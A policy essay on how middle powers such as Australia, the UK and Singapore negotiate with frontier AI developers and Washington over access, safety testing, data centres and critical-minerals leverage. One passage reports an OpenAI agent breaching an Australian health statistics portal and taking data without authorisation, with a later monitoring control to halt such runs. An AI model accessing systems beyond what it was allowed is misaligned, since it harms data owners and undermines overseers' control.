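# How middle powers try to shape frontier AI through agreements with its developers

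## Why countries without frontier AI negotiate with the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Australian government defines it similarly, as the most sophisticated models that current technology allows, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A few companies, nearly all American, build these models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Other countries buy access, and their governments have an interest in how the companies train, test and release the models. Since 2023, several of these governments have dealt directly with the companies, often before passing any law on the subject. Australia signed its first agreement with an AI developer, Anthropic, in April 2026. By November it was also planning a regulator for all such companies.

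Countries in this position are often called middle powers. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, use and governance. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, the AI policy writer Leicht uses a rougher shorthand, the G20 without its two largest AI powers. Singapore is outside the G20 but fits the Chatham House definition well.

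### Some basic terms

Developers train a model by running a long computation on specialised chips that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Each question a user types into a chatbot triggers a small amount of inference on a machine that may be outside the user's country.

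Most leading developers keep their models' weights to themselves and let customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can change, limit or end the service. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep running whatever the developer later decides. But Merchant (2026) points out in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* that a stored copy loses value as newer models appear, and its owner depends on the developer for the next version.

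An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do, and is usually not legally binding. Most agreements between governments and AI developers are MOUs.

### Who makes the models and who has the chips

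Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts "notable" models using a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The list includes models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are heavily cited. In 2025 the United States produced 50 such models, China 30, South Korea 5, and the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong one each. Companies working on their own made 87 of the year's 95 models, and universities made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

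Merchant counts 73 models from the United States and China together in 2024, and 13 from the rest of the world. The two countries accounted for roughly 85% of the total in both 2024 and 2025. Their 2025 count of 80 is not evidence of growth, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region that year.

Frontier models are a subset of notable models, and they come from a narrower field of developers. According to Merchant, American developers built every frontier model, with Chinese developers some months behind. Epoch AI keeps an index that combines many capability tests into one score, and the first five models to set a record on it from September 2024 onwards all came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but it belongs to Google, and Epoch AI's tables list its models as American.

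Epoch AI estimated that, since January 2026, the models anyone can download had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights and a score of about 152. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 159. Other estimates vary with the date and the skill tested. Those below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, except the August 2026 figure, which is the UK institute's, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

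| Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning (furniture assembly) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two general estimates give no sign that open models are catching up, contrary to Semafor's headline. The lag is longer in cyber skills, where governments worry most, than it is in general.

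Whether being a few months behind matters depends on the use. Merchant accepts that an older model may do a given job well, but argues that it falls short once a competitor or an attacker has a better one. That seems right for cyber defence and less obvious for, say, summarising public submissions. Australia also faces the problem that the strongest open-weight models tend to be Chinese, and Merchant thinks security concerns rule China out as a source for the most important uses. An agreement with an American developer also can't control what others do with these models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

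Computing power is about as concentrated as the models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. Merchant gives the two countries around 90% of supercomputing capacity, which matches Epoch AI's May 2025 count of about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China. That older count covers large clusters of chips, while the newer estimate covers chips in general, which may explain the difference.

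Ownership matters as well as location, since an American company may own the chips in a foreign data centre. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Merchant gives the example of an A$7 billion partnership in Australia between OpenAI and the local firm NEXTDC. NEXTDC owns the building, but customers get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

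Merchant cites one estimate that a serious attempt to build frontier AI would cost around US$500 billion. The most detailed Australian proposal for publicly owned "AI factories" would cost A$4.5–5 billion over five years, less than a hundredth of that. France and Canada have backed national companies, Mistral and Cohere, but according to Merchant both are falling further behind and turning towards services for businesses. World computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so a country has to more than triple its own capacity every year to keep its share. Chatham House considers self-sufficiency impossible even for the two leading countries. It does think partial control is possible, and much of the argument among middle powers is about how much.

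### Why a national law reaches only part of the problem

Australia can legislate on what a company does in Australia, including what it sells, how it treats Australians' data and where it puts a data centre. But the choices that shape a model come earlier and mostly happen in the United States. Leicht argued in July 2025 that policy in the places where companies develop AI has an outsized effect on everyone else. He added that middle powers control neither the chips nor the weights, so their access depends on the foreign and trade policies of the great powers.

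On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got into a public website with Australian health statistics and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the Australian government in September. According to The New Indian Express, it is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The government's planned standards would require any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia to report such events rapidly and to have security controls at every stage of a model's development.

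A duty to report might well have saved the government three months, but stopping the agent depended on controls inside OpenAI. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI had since added monitoring that lets staff halt training if a model goes onto the internet when it should not. To check such a system, an Australian regulator needs access to the internal systems of a company in California, and to get it the regulator needs either the company's cooperation or a penalty that the company takes seriously. The heaviest penalty, exclusion from the market, would also take the models away from Australian users.

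The same goes for the safeguards that developers build into their models. Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 were released through an interface to the developer's own servers, the most common form of release. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. Outside testers can question a model released through an interface and study its answers, but they need the developer's consent to examine it more deeply or to test it before release.

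A small market has the least influence over a developer's decision to release a model there. Australia can forbid a foreign company by law to sell a model in the country, but it cannot easily make the company offer one. Merchant expects that developers may raise prices once customers depend on them, or keep their best models out of Australia altogether, and that a shortage of computing power for inference will push them to serve larger markets first. Merchant describes present terms as good, but developers have already restricted access to some models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong in cyber tasks, and gave it first to the US government and a small group of mostly American firms. Australian organisations got access later. OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to users it had vetted. The US government can also intervene, as in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic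 to suspend foreign access to two models.

A government that wants early warning, testing before release or a place among the first users therefore has to ask the company. It can still use law to attach conditions to things the company wants. The parliamentary committee, for instance, recommended that companies give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in the country.

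### How governments came to deal with the companies directly

The practice began with testing. At an international AI safety summit held by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments, including Australia's, and the leading developers voluntarily agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement gave the new safety institutes a task, but each still had to arrange its own access with each company.

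The United Kingdom then moved to written agreements with individual companies, signing with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These agreements had a broader agenda. The government had first approached the companies to test their products, and it was now becoming their customer and partner as well. As Merchant notes, all three agreements commit the developer to putting AI to use inside government.

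The companies also had reasons to want these agreements, which may give a developer a new market, a place to build data centres or a way into the public service. In May 2025 OpenAI started a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which offered governments versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs and help with data centres on their own soil. The company could now approach governments itself, with a package ready to discuss.

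Australia turned to these agreements fairly late. It considered a dedicated AI Act like the European Union's, but dropped the idea in 2025 and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age. It signed an MOU with Anthropic in April 2026, and by August it had another with Microsoft, which is mainly a large cloud provider in this setting. The practice has kept spreading. On 14 October 2026, Singapore signed its own MOU with Anthropic, announced at the opening of the company's Singapore office. The agreement includes technical exchanges on evaluating models for safety and security, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026).

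### The Australian case by date

- November 2025: The government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, which Hill (2025) reported would start work in early 2026.
- March 2026: The government set out its expectations of large data centres, among them, as Computer Weekly notes, that they underwrite their own new power supply.
- April 2026: Australia and Anthropic signed an MOU, the country's first with an AI developer.
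- June 2026: The US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic then suspended the models for everyone.
- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal.
- 15 July 2026: The government set up an Office of AI and said it expected to legislate national standards in early 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*.
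- September 2026: OpenAI told the government about the June breach and apologised.
- September 2026: With PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), the prime minister's department began a consultation on AI training and large data centres. The government's cyber chief pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to train models in Australia, as told in Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).
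- September 2026: Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre lease, for a planned 2.16-gigawatt site near Brisbane, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*.
- 12 October 2026: A parliamentary committee that began in August advised the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies.
- 10 November 2026: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator and the mandatory safeguards described in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). He also accepted a review's 18 recommendations, which, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, set no reporting rule or start date.
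- Late November 2026: The committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations, by the count in Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. They include computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

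## Choosing the aim, the counterpart and the legal form

A government that opens talks with an AI developer usually wants several things at once, and its departments may not agree on which comes first. Five aims come up repeatedly:

- Access to models, for government and for the wider economy. The most demanding version is capability parity, meaning access to the same models, at the same time, as users in the United States.
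- Information about risks, such as early word of what a new model can do and prompt reports when something goes wrong.
- Influence over how developers build models and how the models behave.
- Investment, above all in data centres.
- Help in using AI, for example engineers who adapt a model to a public service, or training for civil servants.

### Where the aims conflict

A company choosing a site for a data centre can compare countries, so a government that fears losing the project has a reason to delay awkward demands about safety. Keir Starmer's government in the United Kingdom, for example, relied largely on American investment to turn AI into economic growth, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Critics accused it of weakening regulation to look friendly to business and of favouring large technology companies when it consulted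 on policy. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the computing company CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment in September 2025, but within a year companies had abandoned some of the pledges.

Kirkwood's evidence is mostly about digital tax and online safety. The UK funds an AI Security Institute at £66 million a year, far more than Canada or Australia spends on its own institute, so a government can evidently court investors and still test models. Courting investors is more likely to affect what the government is willing to make compulsory.

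Access can conflict with safety too. If Australia insists on testing each model before its local release, Australian users may get it later than Americans, which defeats the aim of parity. Testing before the worldwide release avoids the delay, but only the developer can arrange that. A government may also want looser usage rules for its own agencies than for everyone else.

When a developer helps a government department use AI, switching to another developer's model becomes expensive once the department has built its work around the first. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends that governments build or buy the software around the model separately, so that they can replace the model. This gives up some of the convenience that makes a developer's help attractive.

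Governments can also easily mistake investment for access. Merchant criticises the Australian Government for treating American-owned data centres in Australia as a form of sovereignty while taking access to the models for granted. A data centre near Brisbane may serve customers in Tokyo, or train a model that Australians receive late.

Merchant's main aim is access, both to models on a par with American users and to reliable computing power inside Australia for sensitive work. Merchant treats safety testing mainly as a service that Australia could offer the United States in return. A government that cares as much about risk information or how models behave can still use this framework, but it has to add those aims.

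### Three counterparts

Merchant's report, which the United States Studies Centre in Sydney published in August 2026, divides the negotiation into three layers: the US Government, the developers and the large cloud providers. Each controls something the others cannot give.

Only the US Government can lift American export controls or promise not to apply them, so a developer cannot guarantee access on its own. It can promise to serve Australia for as long as Washington allows, and agree in advance how much notice and help customers will get if that ends. Merchant wants Australia to seek recognition as a trusted destination, exempt from export controls on frontier models. The precedent is AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under it, Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, which made Australia eligible for defence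 trade without licences. But that certification was already in place in June 2026, when the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, including Australians. Australia would therefore need an exemption that names AI models.

Washington can offer less on the other aims. It can remove a prohibition, but the developer still decides whether, when and at what price to sell in Australia. Early testing and news of incidents also depend on the developer, and only the developer can change how it trains the next model.

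Merchant wants agreements with developers to cover both government and private customers. Government agencies would get full parity, prompt access to new releases, models installed on classified systems and no unreasonable limits on use. Private customers would be assured of capability, timing and prices no worse than American customers get, possibly with a price ceiling. Leicht proposes a similar framework, objecting that most businesses otherwise buy AI on the developer's standard terms, which they can seldom enforce, from young companies that are still experimenting with their prices and products. A national agreement could protect small firms that have no chance of negotiating for themselves, but it would be hard to get. According to Merchant, even the UK's agreements with three developers set no conditions for the wider market.

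Large cloud providers control the machines, so they can reserve computing power in Australia, commit to keeping it running and upgraded, and fix its price. The Australian Government already depends on them heavily. Its GovAI platform for public servants runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's cloud. AWS will also operate a A$2 billion Top Secret platform due in 2027, and the government has no alternative at that classification level. In return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price, Australia can offer land, energy and predictable planning approvals. The government does not yet include such commitments in its expectations of data centre companies, although Microsoft has signed an MOU that aligns it with those expectations.

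Some projects need all three counterparts. To run a new frontier model on the Top Secret platform, Australia would need the US government's permission, the developer's agreement to install the weights there, and enough suitable chips from AWS. Small Australian cloud companies, such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud, can't replace AWS at present because none of them hosts frontier models.

Leicht ranks the risks to an importing country, which helps it decide where to start. The mildest is that a supplier keeps raising its prices, and the remedy is to have other suppliers to choose from. The second is a shortage, in which companies divert computing power to training or to domestic customers. Commitments from several cloud providers reduce that risk, though a supplier can always cite a constraint that the contract doesn't cover. The most serious is a complete cut-off, and an understanding with the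 US government matters most for preventing it. Leicht thinks a cut-off would badly damage American credibility and the companies' business, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Four legal forms

Governments can put agreed terms into an MOU, a procurement contract, a condition on a planning or investment approval, or an agreement with another government. The table gives the usual position for each, though the wording of a particular document can change it.

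| Form | Enforceability | Speed | Publicity | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOU with a company | Usually none in court | Fast, with no tender or new law | Usually announced, often with the text | Complaint, bad publicity, an end to cooperation |
| Procurement contract | Strong within its terms | Months or longer, with a tender | Award usually public, details often confidential | Damages, service credits or termination |
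| Condition on an approval | Strong if the law gives a power to impose it | Depends on when the company applies | Often public | Penalties, or loss of the approval |
| Agreement between governments | A treaty binds in international law; an MOU does not | An MOU can be quick, a treaty often takes years | Text usually public | Diplomatic protest, suspension or withdrawal |

An MOU suits work that neither side can specify in advance, such as joint research on safety tests. Its force is political, and Merchant argues that public agreements make it harder to withdraw access, because a government that has praised a partner's strategic value looks bad when it abandons that partner. A company that cancels an ordinary contract risks less embarrassment. The argument is plausible, but publicity may be a weak deterrent, since Washington put its widely publicised technology deal with the UK on hold after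 three months.

Contracts are better for anything a buyer can measure, such as hours of service, the delay before a new model arrives or the right to move data elsewhere, but they bind only the companies that sign them. If the US Government ordered an American cloud provider to restrict its service in Australia, the contract and Australian law would give the Australian Government ways to resist, but Merchant warns that Australia might not prevail where both countries claim jurisdiction. Any compensation would arrive after Australia had lost access to the model.

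A host government has the most leverage over a company before construction of a data centre starts, when the company still needs its approval. The balance is less clear later, because the company cannot easily move expensive hardware, but a government that closes a data centre for breaching a condition also loses the computing power inside it. Graduated penalties are therefore more useful than the power to revoke the whole approval. Approval conditions are also a poor way to reach a developer that serves Australia entirely from abroad and never applies for approval.

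Whatever the legal form, the parties should settle in advance what happens when cooperation stops. Chatham House advises countries that align closely with a great power to write down each side's obligations, guarantees of access, rules for data and the conditions for suspension. It also recommends keeping enough technical skill at home to assess foreign systems and switch suppliers. It cites the United Arab Emirates as an example of a well-negotiated alignment. The country used its capital and energy to win access to advanced American models and a large data centre project, but few middle powers have as much money to offer.

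### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States has used agreements between governments mainly to promote its own technology. It signed Technology Prosperity Deals with the United Kingdom in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Michael Kratsios, its head of science and technology policy, described the British deal as a way to export American technology and spread "pro-innovation policies". In Japan, according to the American Institute of Physics, he said the United States rejected global governance of AI innovation and preferred bilateral agreements.

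The British text, which the White House published as *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments intend to run joint research programmes, share computing power among scientists and promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. They also plan for the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to exchange staff, develop standards and improve their understanding of the most advanced models.

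The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) has similar clauses on exports and "pro-innovation" policy. It adds stricter enforcement of controls on sensitive technology and an effort to harmonise the two countries' AI guidelines. It also describes "refocusing" the partnership between the safety institutes to put measurement and industry standards first and make continued AI adoption a goal. The institutes would still study advanced models, but with more attention to commercial use than in the British text.

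The Korean deal also covers policy, exports and datasets prepared for AI, according to Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU to Bolster Tech and AI* (2025). The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) adds that the United States will work with Korea to reduce burdens on technology companies and remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. The technology deal itself therefore includes a trade demand, which fits Chatham House's warning that an aligned country may have to accept the larger power's standards and rules.

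None of the three deals is legally binding. The British and Japanese texts contain no commitment to provide money or access to frontier models, and they give neither safety institute a right to test one. A government that wants access or risk information can at most use these texts as a basis for requesting it.

#### How the British deal stalled

The Japanese deal took effect on signature. The British one was to take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade arrangement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. On 16 December 2025, British officials confirmed that Washington had paused the British technology deal. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported that American officials were frustrated by the UK's online safety rules, its digital services tax and its restrictions on food. A report the next day, Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks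 to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025), added rules on industrial goods. Food standards have nothing to do with AI, and the tax and online safety rules affect American technology companies but are not rules for frontier models.

The UK had little recourse. In January 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the deal created no legal obligations and was a "political and policy-level understanding", according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). When asked later that month whether the deal was suspended, he said the UK looked forward to resuming work. In February Christy reported for Reuters, citing the Financial Times, that officials had tentatively restarted discussions on nuclear energy and a fusion summit.

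The British text also called for a working group of ministers within six months of the deal taking effect. An MP asked about it in May, and Narayan replied on 5 June, mentioning continuing discussions but no group (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). On the same day, the business secretary, Peter Kyle, suggested that the UK and the European Union explore a similar partnership (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026).

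Pressure continued over the UK's digital services tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. British ministers had said in December that they would not negotiate it away. In August 2026, after the Trump administration threatened 100% tariffs and said it was not bluffing, the UK signalled that it might reconsider (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In late October, Kirkwood described the revival of the technology deal as partial, with talks on the tax and online safety still stalled.

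Other cooperation continued, and the UK signed its MOU with Google DeepMind in the month of the pause. In September 2026 the UK and US defence ministries announced a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). A government is therefore safer with several agreements than with one that depends on the rest of the relationship. South Korea now has agreements at two layers, since its science ministry has signed a safety MOU with Anthropic, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What the San Francisco AI Summit Means for U.S.-Korea Tech Cooperation*.

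#### Where Australia stands

At a meeting in October 2025, Australia and the United States agreed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal of their own and reached an agreement on critical minerals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced the planned technology deal alongside wider access for American beef and a forecast that Australian pension funds would have $1.44 trillion invested in the United States by 2035. The two governments had still not finished the technology deal when Merchant's report appeared on 20 August 2026.

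Merchant recommends that Australia complete its deal with Washington, with access to frontier AI named as a priority and no link to unrelated negotiations. Keeping the deal separate may be hard, because by Merchant's own account Australia got into the talks through its minerals and its role in defence. It would be asking Washington to ignore links that it had used itself. A standalone text would still help, since Washington could not cite an agreed condition when it wanted to pause the deal. Washington could still withdraw, as either side can from the Japanese deal, which has no trade condition. If the two sides cannot agree on a date, withdrawal from that deal takes effect 180 days after notice.

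Australia's planned AI regulator could also become a trade issue. Kirkwood notes that the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and regulations it thinks discriminate against American companies. Before it signs, Australia would do well to decide which safety rules it will not trade away. It would also do well to seek the exemption for AI models in American export rules, where it would carry more weight than in an MOU.

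### Matching the aims to counterparts and forms

| Aim | Counterpart | Most suitable form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for the wider economy | Developers for timing and price; the US Government for export permission | National framework agreement with each developer; agreement between governments, backed by an exemption in US export rules | Washington can change its rules, and developers have little reason to accept price limits |
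| Access for sensitive government work | Developers for the models; large cloud providers for the machines | Procurement contracts, with capacity commitments as a condition of data centre approvals | US orders may override the contract |
| Information about risks | Developers | MOU for early testing; approval conditions or domestic law for incident reports | Testing before release depends largely on consent |
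| Influence over how models are built and behave | Developers | MOU for joint research; contract terms for versions that government buys | Weak reach over general models trained abroad |
| Investment | Large cloud providers and developers | Approval conditions with dates and penalties | Companies can drop a project before they build |
| Help in using AI | Developers or large cloud providers | Procurement contract with a right to switch supplier | Dependence grows with use |

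## Measuring what leverage a country has

Merchant's strategy is managed dependence, which means accepting reliance on foreign AI while negotiating terms that make that reliance harder to exploit. To get such terms, Australia needs something the other side would not want to lose. Merchant considers critical minerals, sites for data centres, and skill in testing models for security risks. She concludes that none yet gives Australia enough leverage, though investment could change that.

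### The conditions an asset has to meet

In Merchant's scheme, an asset gives a country leverage if it meets three conditions:

- It is critical. Other parts of the AI supply chain cannot work without it.
- It is hard to substitute. The United States cannot redesign the technology to do without it.
- It is scarce. The country is the only source or the main one, and the United States cannot easily find another or build its own.

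Substitution depends on whether a buyer can use a different material or design, while scarcity depends on whether it can find a different seller. Batteries need lithium, for example, but a buyer who falls out with Australia can get it from Chile.

Merchant adds a fourth condition, a credible threat to withhold the asset, for countries that are not allies of the United States or that keep their options open between Washington and Beijing. She calls such a threat incoherent for a close ally. American buyers want Australian minerals largely because they expect Australia to keep selling them. If Australia threatened to stop, they would look for another supplier, and the minerals would lose some of the value the threat relied on.

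She instead proposes cooperative leverage, the bargaining power a country gets from being hard to replace, without threatening to withhold anything. Her model is defence. Australia hosts American forces and shares intelligence, and it gained access to advanced military technology under AUKUS without threatening to end either.

### Can a supplier gain from a threat it will never make?

Suppose Washington values Australia's supply at V, and p is the chance of losing that supply if it refuses Australia equal access to AI. Washington's expected loss from refusing is then roughly p × V. If Australia would never withhold supply, p is zero and so is the expected loss, even if Australia has a monopoly. Trust in Australia raises V by making its supply more valuable, but it also leads Washington to expect a low p.

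The defence example is inconclusive. Australia could reduce its hosting of American forces, and the US government knows this, so the possibility may have some effect even if Australia never makes the threat.

Cooperative leverage looks more plausible for supply that does not exist yet. New refineries outside China usually need public money, and a government that gets little in return has less reason to provide it. Australia can therefore link its next investment to terms on AI without restricting existing shipments.

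Some concessions also require little of Washington, as Leicht argued in a June 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that exemptions for allies are not especially rare, and that a small incentive may be enough for someone involved in the decision to argue for one. A small incentive might win an exemption from export controls, but it is less likely to win a guaranteed share of scarce computing power, which American customers would have to give up.

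Australia's experience so far is not encouraging. Its October 2025 minerals agreement with the United States, the *United States-Australia Framework For Securing of Supply* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), calls for at least $1 billion in financing for projects in each country within six months. It also provides for faster permits and price floors to protect producers. It contains no terms on AI, creates no legal obligations, and allows either side to leave on 30 days' notice.

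The minerals agreement also did not bring a quick technology deal or spare Australians from the June order. Merchant can fairly reply that Australia had not yet built up the assets she has in mind. But Australia offered to cooperate on minerals before it had any terms on AI, so it now has less to bargain with in the AI negotiation.

China has used the threat that Merchant rules out. It suspended rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 after ships collided near disputed islands, according to USCC's *Chained to China* (2025). In December 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* reports that China's worldwide exports of unwrought gallium fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered in 2026 despite a trade truce.

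The ban also gave China a new competitor. At the ground-breaking for a gallium plant, Australia's resources minister, Madeleine King, said that Australia would not usually have made the metal because it was freely available on the world market (Australian Department of Industry, *Press conference launching gallium project*). This supports Merchant's view that threats drive customers away, although the effect can be slow, as China still processed about 90% of the world's rare earths fifteen years after its dispute with Japan.

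### Australia's minerals in numbers

Manufacturers need refined material, and China's hold is strongest in refining. Merchant therefore measures Australia's share of processed supply from outside China. Her projections are for 2030, except those for gallium, which are for 2028–29.

| Material | What it does | Australia's projected share outside China | China's share of world supply |
|---|---|---|---|
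| Neodymium and praseodymium | Make strong permanent magnets for motors, fans and disk drives | 68% | 60–70% in 2030 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Help those magnets keep their strength when hot | 40% | 91% in 2030 |
| Lithium | Stores energy in batteries, including those that back up data centres | 14% | About 60% of refining now |
| Gallium | Forms compounds used in power electronics, lasers and radar | 32%, or 55% with a second plant | About 98% of primary production now |

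For rare earths and gallium, Merchant added up the design capacity of named plants, using the start dates their operators have announced. For lithium, she used national projections from the International Energy Agency. All the figures depend on companies building the announced plants on time and running them at full capacity. A delay at an Australian plant would lower Australia's share, and so would a new plant in another country.

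The shares look smaller against world supply. If China produces 60–70% of the neodymium and praseodymium, Australia's 68% share of production outside China is 20–27% of the world total. The 68% also includes all production that is Australian-owned or uses Australian ore, wherever the refining happens. Lynas, an Australian company, refines in Malaysia, and the Australian government has less control over a plant there than over one in Australia.

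Merchant considers neodymium and praseodymium the only materials in which Australia's projected share is large enough for leverage. She gives no cut-off, but she accepts 68%, expects 55% to be enough for gallium and rejects 40% for dysprosium and terbium, so she seems to want about half. That may be too strict. Australia would be the largest single source of dysprosium and terbium outside China, and the 40% leaves out Lynas, which does not publish its output. Market share is also only a rough guide to whether other suppliers could replace Australia's supply in time, which is what matters to a buyer. Australia's lack of leverage is clearer in lithium, since Chile and Argentina together would supply about 62% of the market outside China.

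#### How the gallium share is computed

The 32% figure depends on a single plant, which will extract gallium at an alumina refinery in Wagerup, Western Australia. Its planned capacity is 100 tonnes a year, or about 10% of world demand, according to Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026). The partners made their final investment decision in July 2026.

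Merchant divides the 100 tonnes by the projected output of all plants that don't rely on China for mining or refining. She leaves out refiners outside China that use Chinese metal, because Beijing could cut them off too. Her result is 32%, so the projected output must be about 310 tonnes. But Wagerup is to produce only 60 tonnes in its first phase, which would give Australia about 22%.

The second plant would be at Pinjarra, another alumina refinery. To raise the share to 55%, it would have to add roughly 160 tonnes, more than Wagerup. Merchant treats the plant as conditional on a finished feasibility study, an investment decision and government approval for the Huntly mine, which would supply the refinery for decades.

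#### Who could withhold it, and from whom

Australia would find it hard to hold back this gallium. The American company Alcoa owns the refinery and will build and run the gallium plant. Alcoa (2025) expected to set up a joint venture for the plant with the US and Australian governments. Japan takes part through a venture between the trading company Sojitz and a state minerals agency, according to Clayton Utz (2026), the law firm that advised it. King said that most products containing gallium are made in Japan, South Korea and the United States, and that Australia's refined metal goes to those countries under open trade.

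The Australian Government has a role before production starts. Export Finance Australia, its export credit agency, has committed nearly A$70 million to Wagerup, and the government's Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve can guarantee purchases when Chinese producers push prices down. The reserve can also buy metal that has no customer yet and direct it to allies. A public stake in Pinjarra would be sensible to negotiate over because nobody has committed that money yet. The Huntly approval is less suitable because a minister who traded an environmental decision for AI access would invite a court challenge.

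Gallium is also less directly important to AI than the projections suggest, because the processors that run AI models are made of silicon. *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs) stresses gallium's use in chips for advanced American military technology, so a shortage would probably affect the Pentagon before it affected an AI developer.

American buyers have also found other sources of gallium. The Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers* notes that the United States imports all the gallium it uses. According to CSIS, total American imports of unwrought gallium rose sharply in 2025, while China's share fell below 5%, from about 38% in 2022. Some of this metal may still have come from China through other countries, which would make it a weak substitute, but for now it reduces what Washington would offer to secure Australian supply.

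### Data centres and security testing

Computing power easily meets the first two of Merchant's conditions. Developers cannot train or run models without it, and more efficient models have not reduced total demand. It is less clear that computing power is scarce, because many countries can host a data centre. Merchant counts disclosed commitments by the large American cloud providers of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia. Australia has 23% of this three-country total and a smaller share of the region's, because Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand also host substantial capacity.

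These amounts are for data centres in general, which in Asia mostly means inference and ordinary cloud services. Merchant sees a better opportunity in training. A company that trains a frontier model abroad needs a host it trusts, because it has to protect the model's weights and any dangerous abilities that appear during the run. Australia belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, and already hosts the sensitive American facility at Pine Gap. It also has land and sunshine. Merchant sees Canada as Australia's main rival among the other members, ruling out the United Kingdom because of its electricity prices and lack of land, and New Zealand because it generates too little power.

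Merchant expects the leverage to go to the first country that becomes a training hub, because companies will not want to repeat such a large investment elsewhere. But she also reports that the computing power used for frontier training doubles about every six months. If that continues, developers will need many sites, so later hosts could still get business and the first would have a head start rather than a monopoly. Trust may also matter less than she thinks, since the United Arab Emirates got a very large American project without belonging to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

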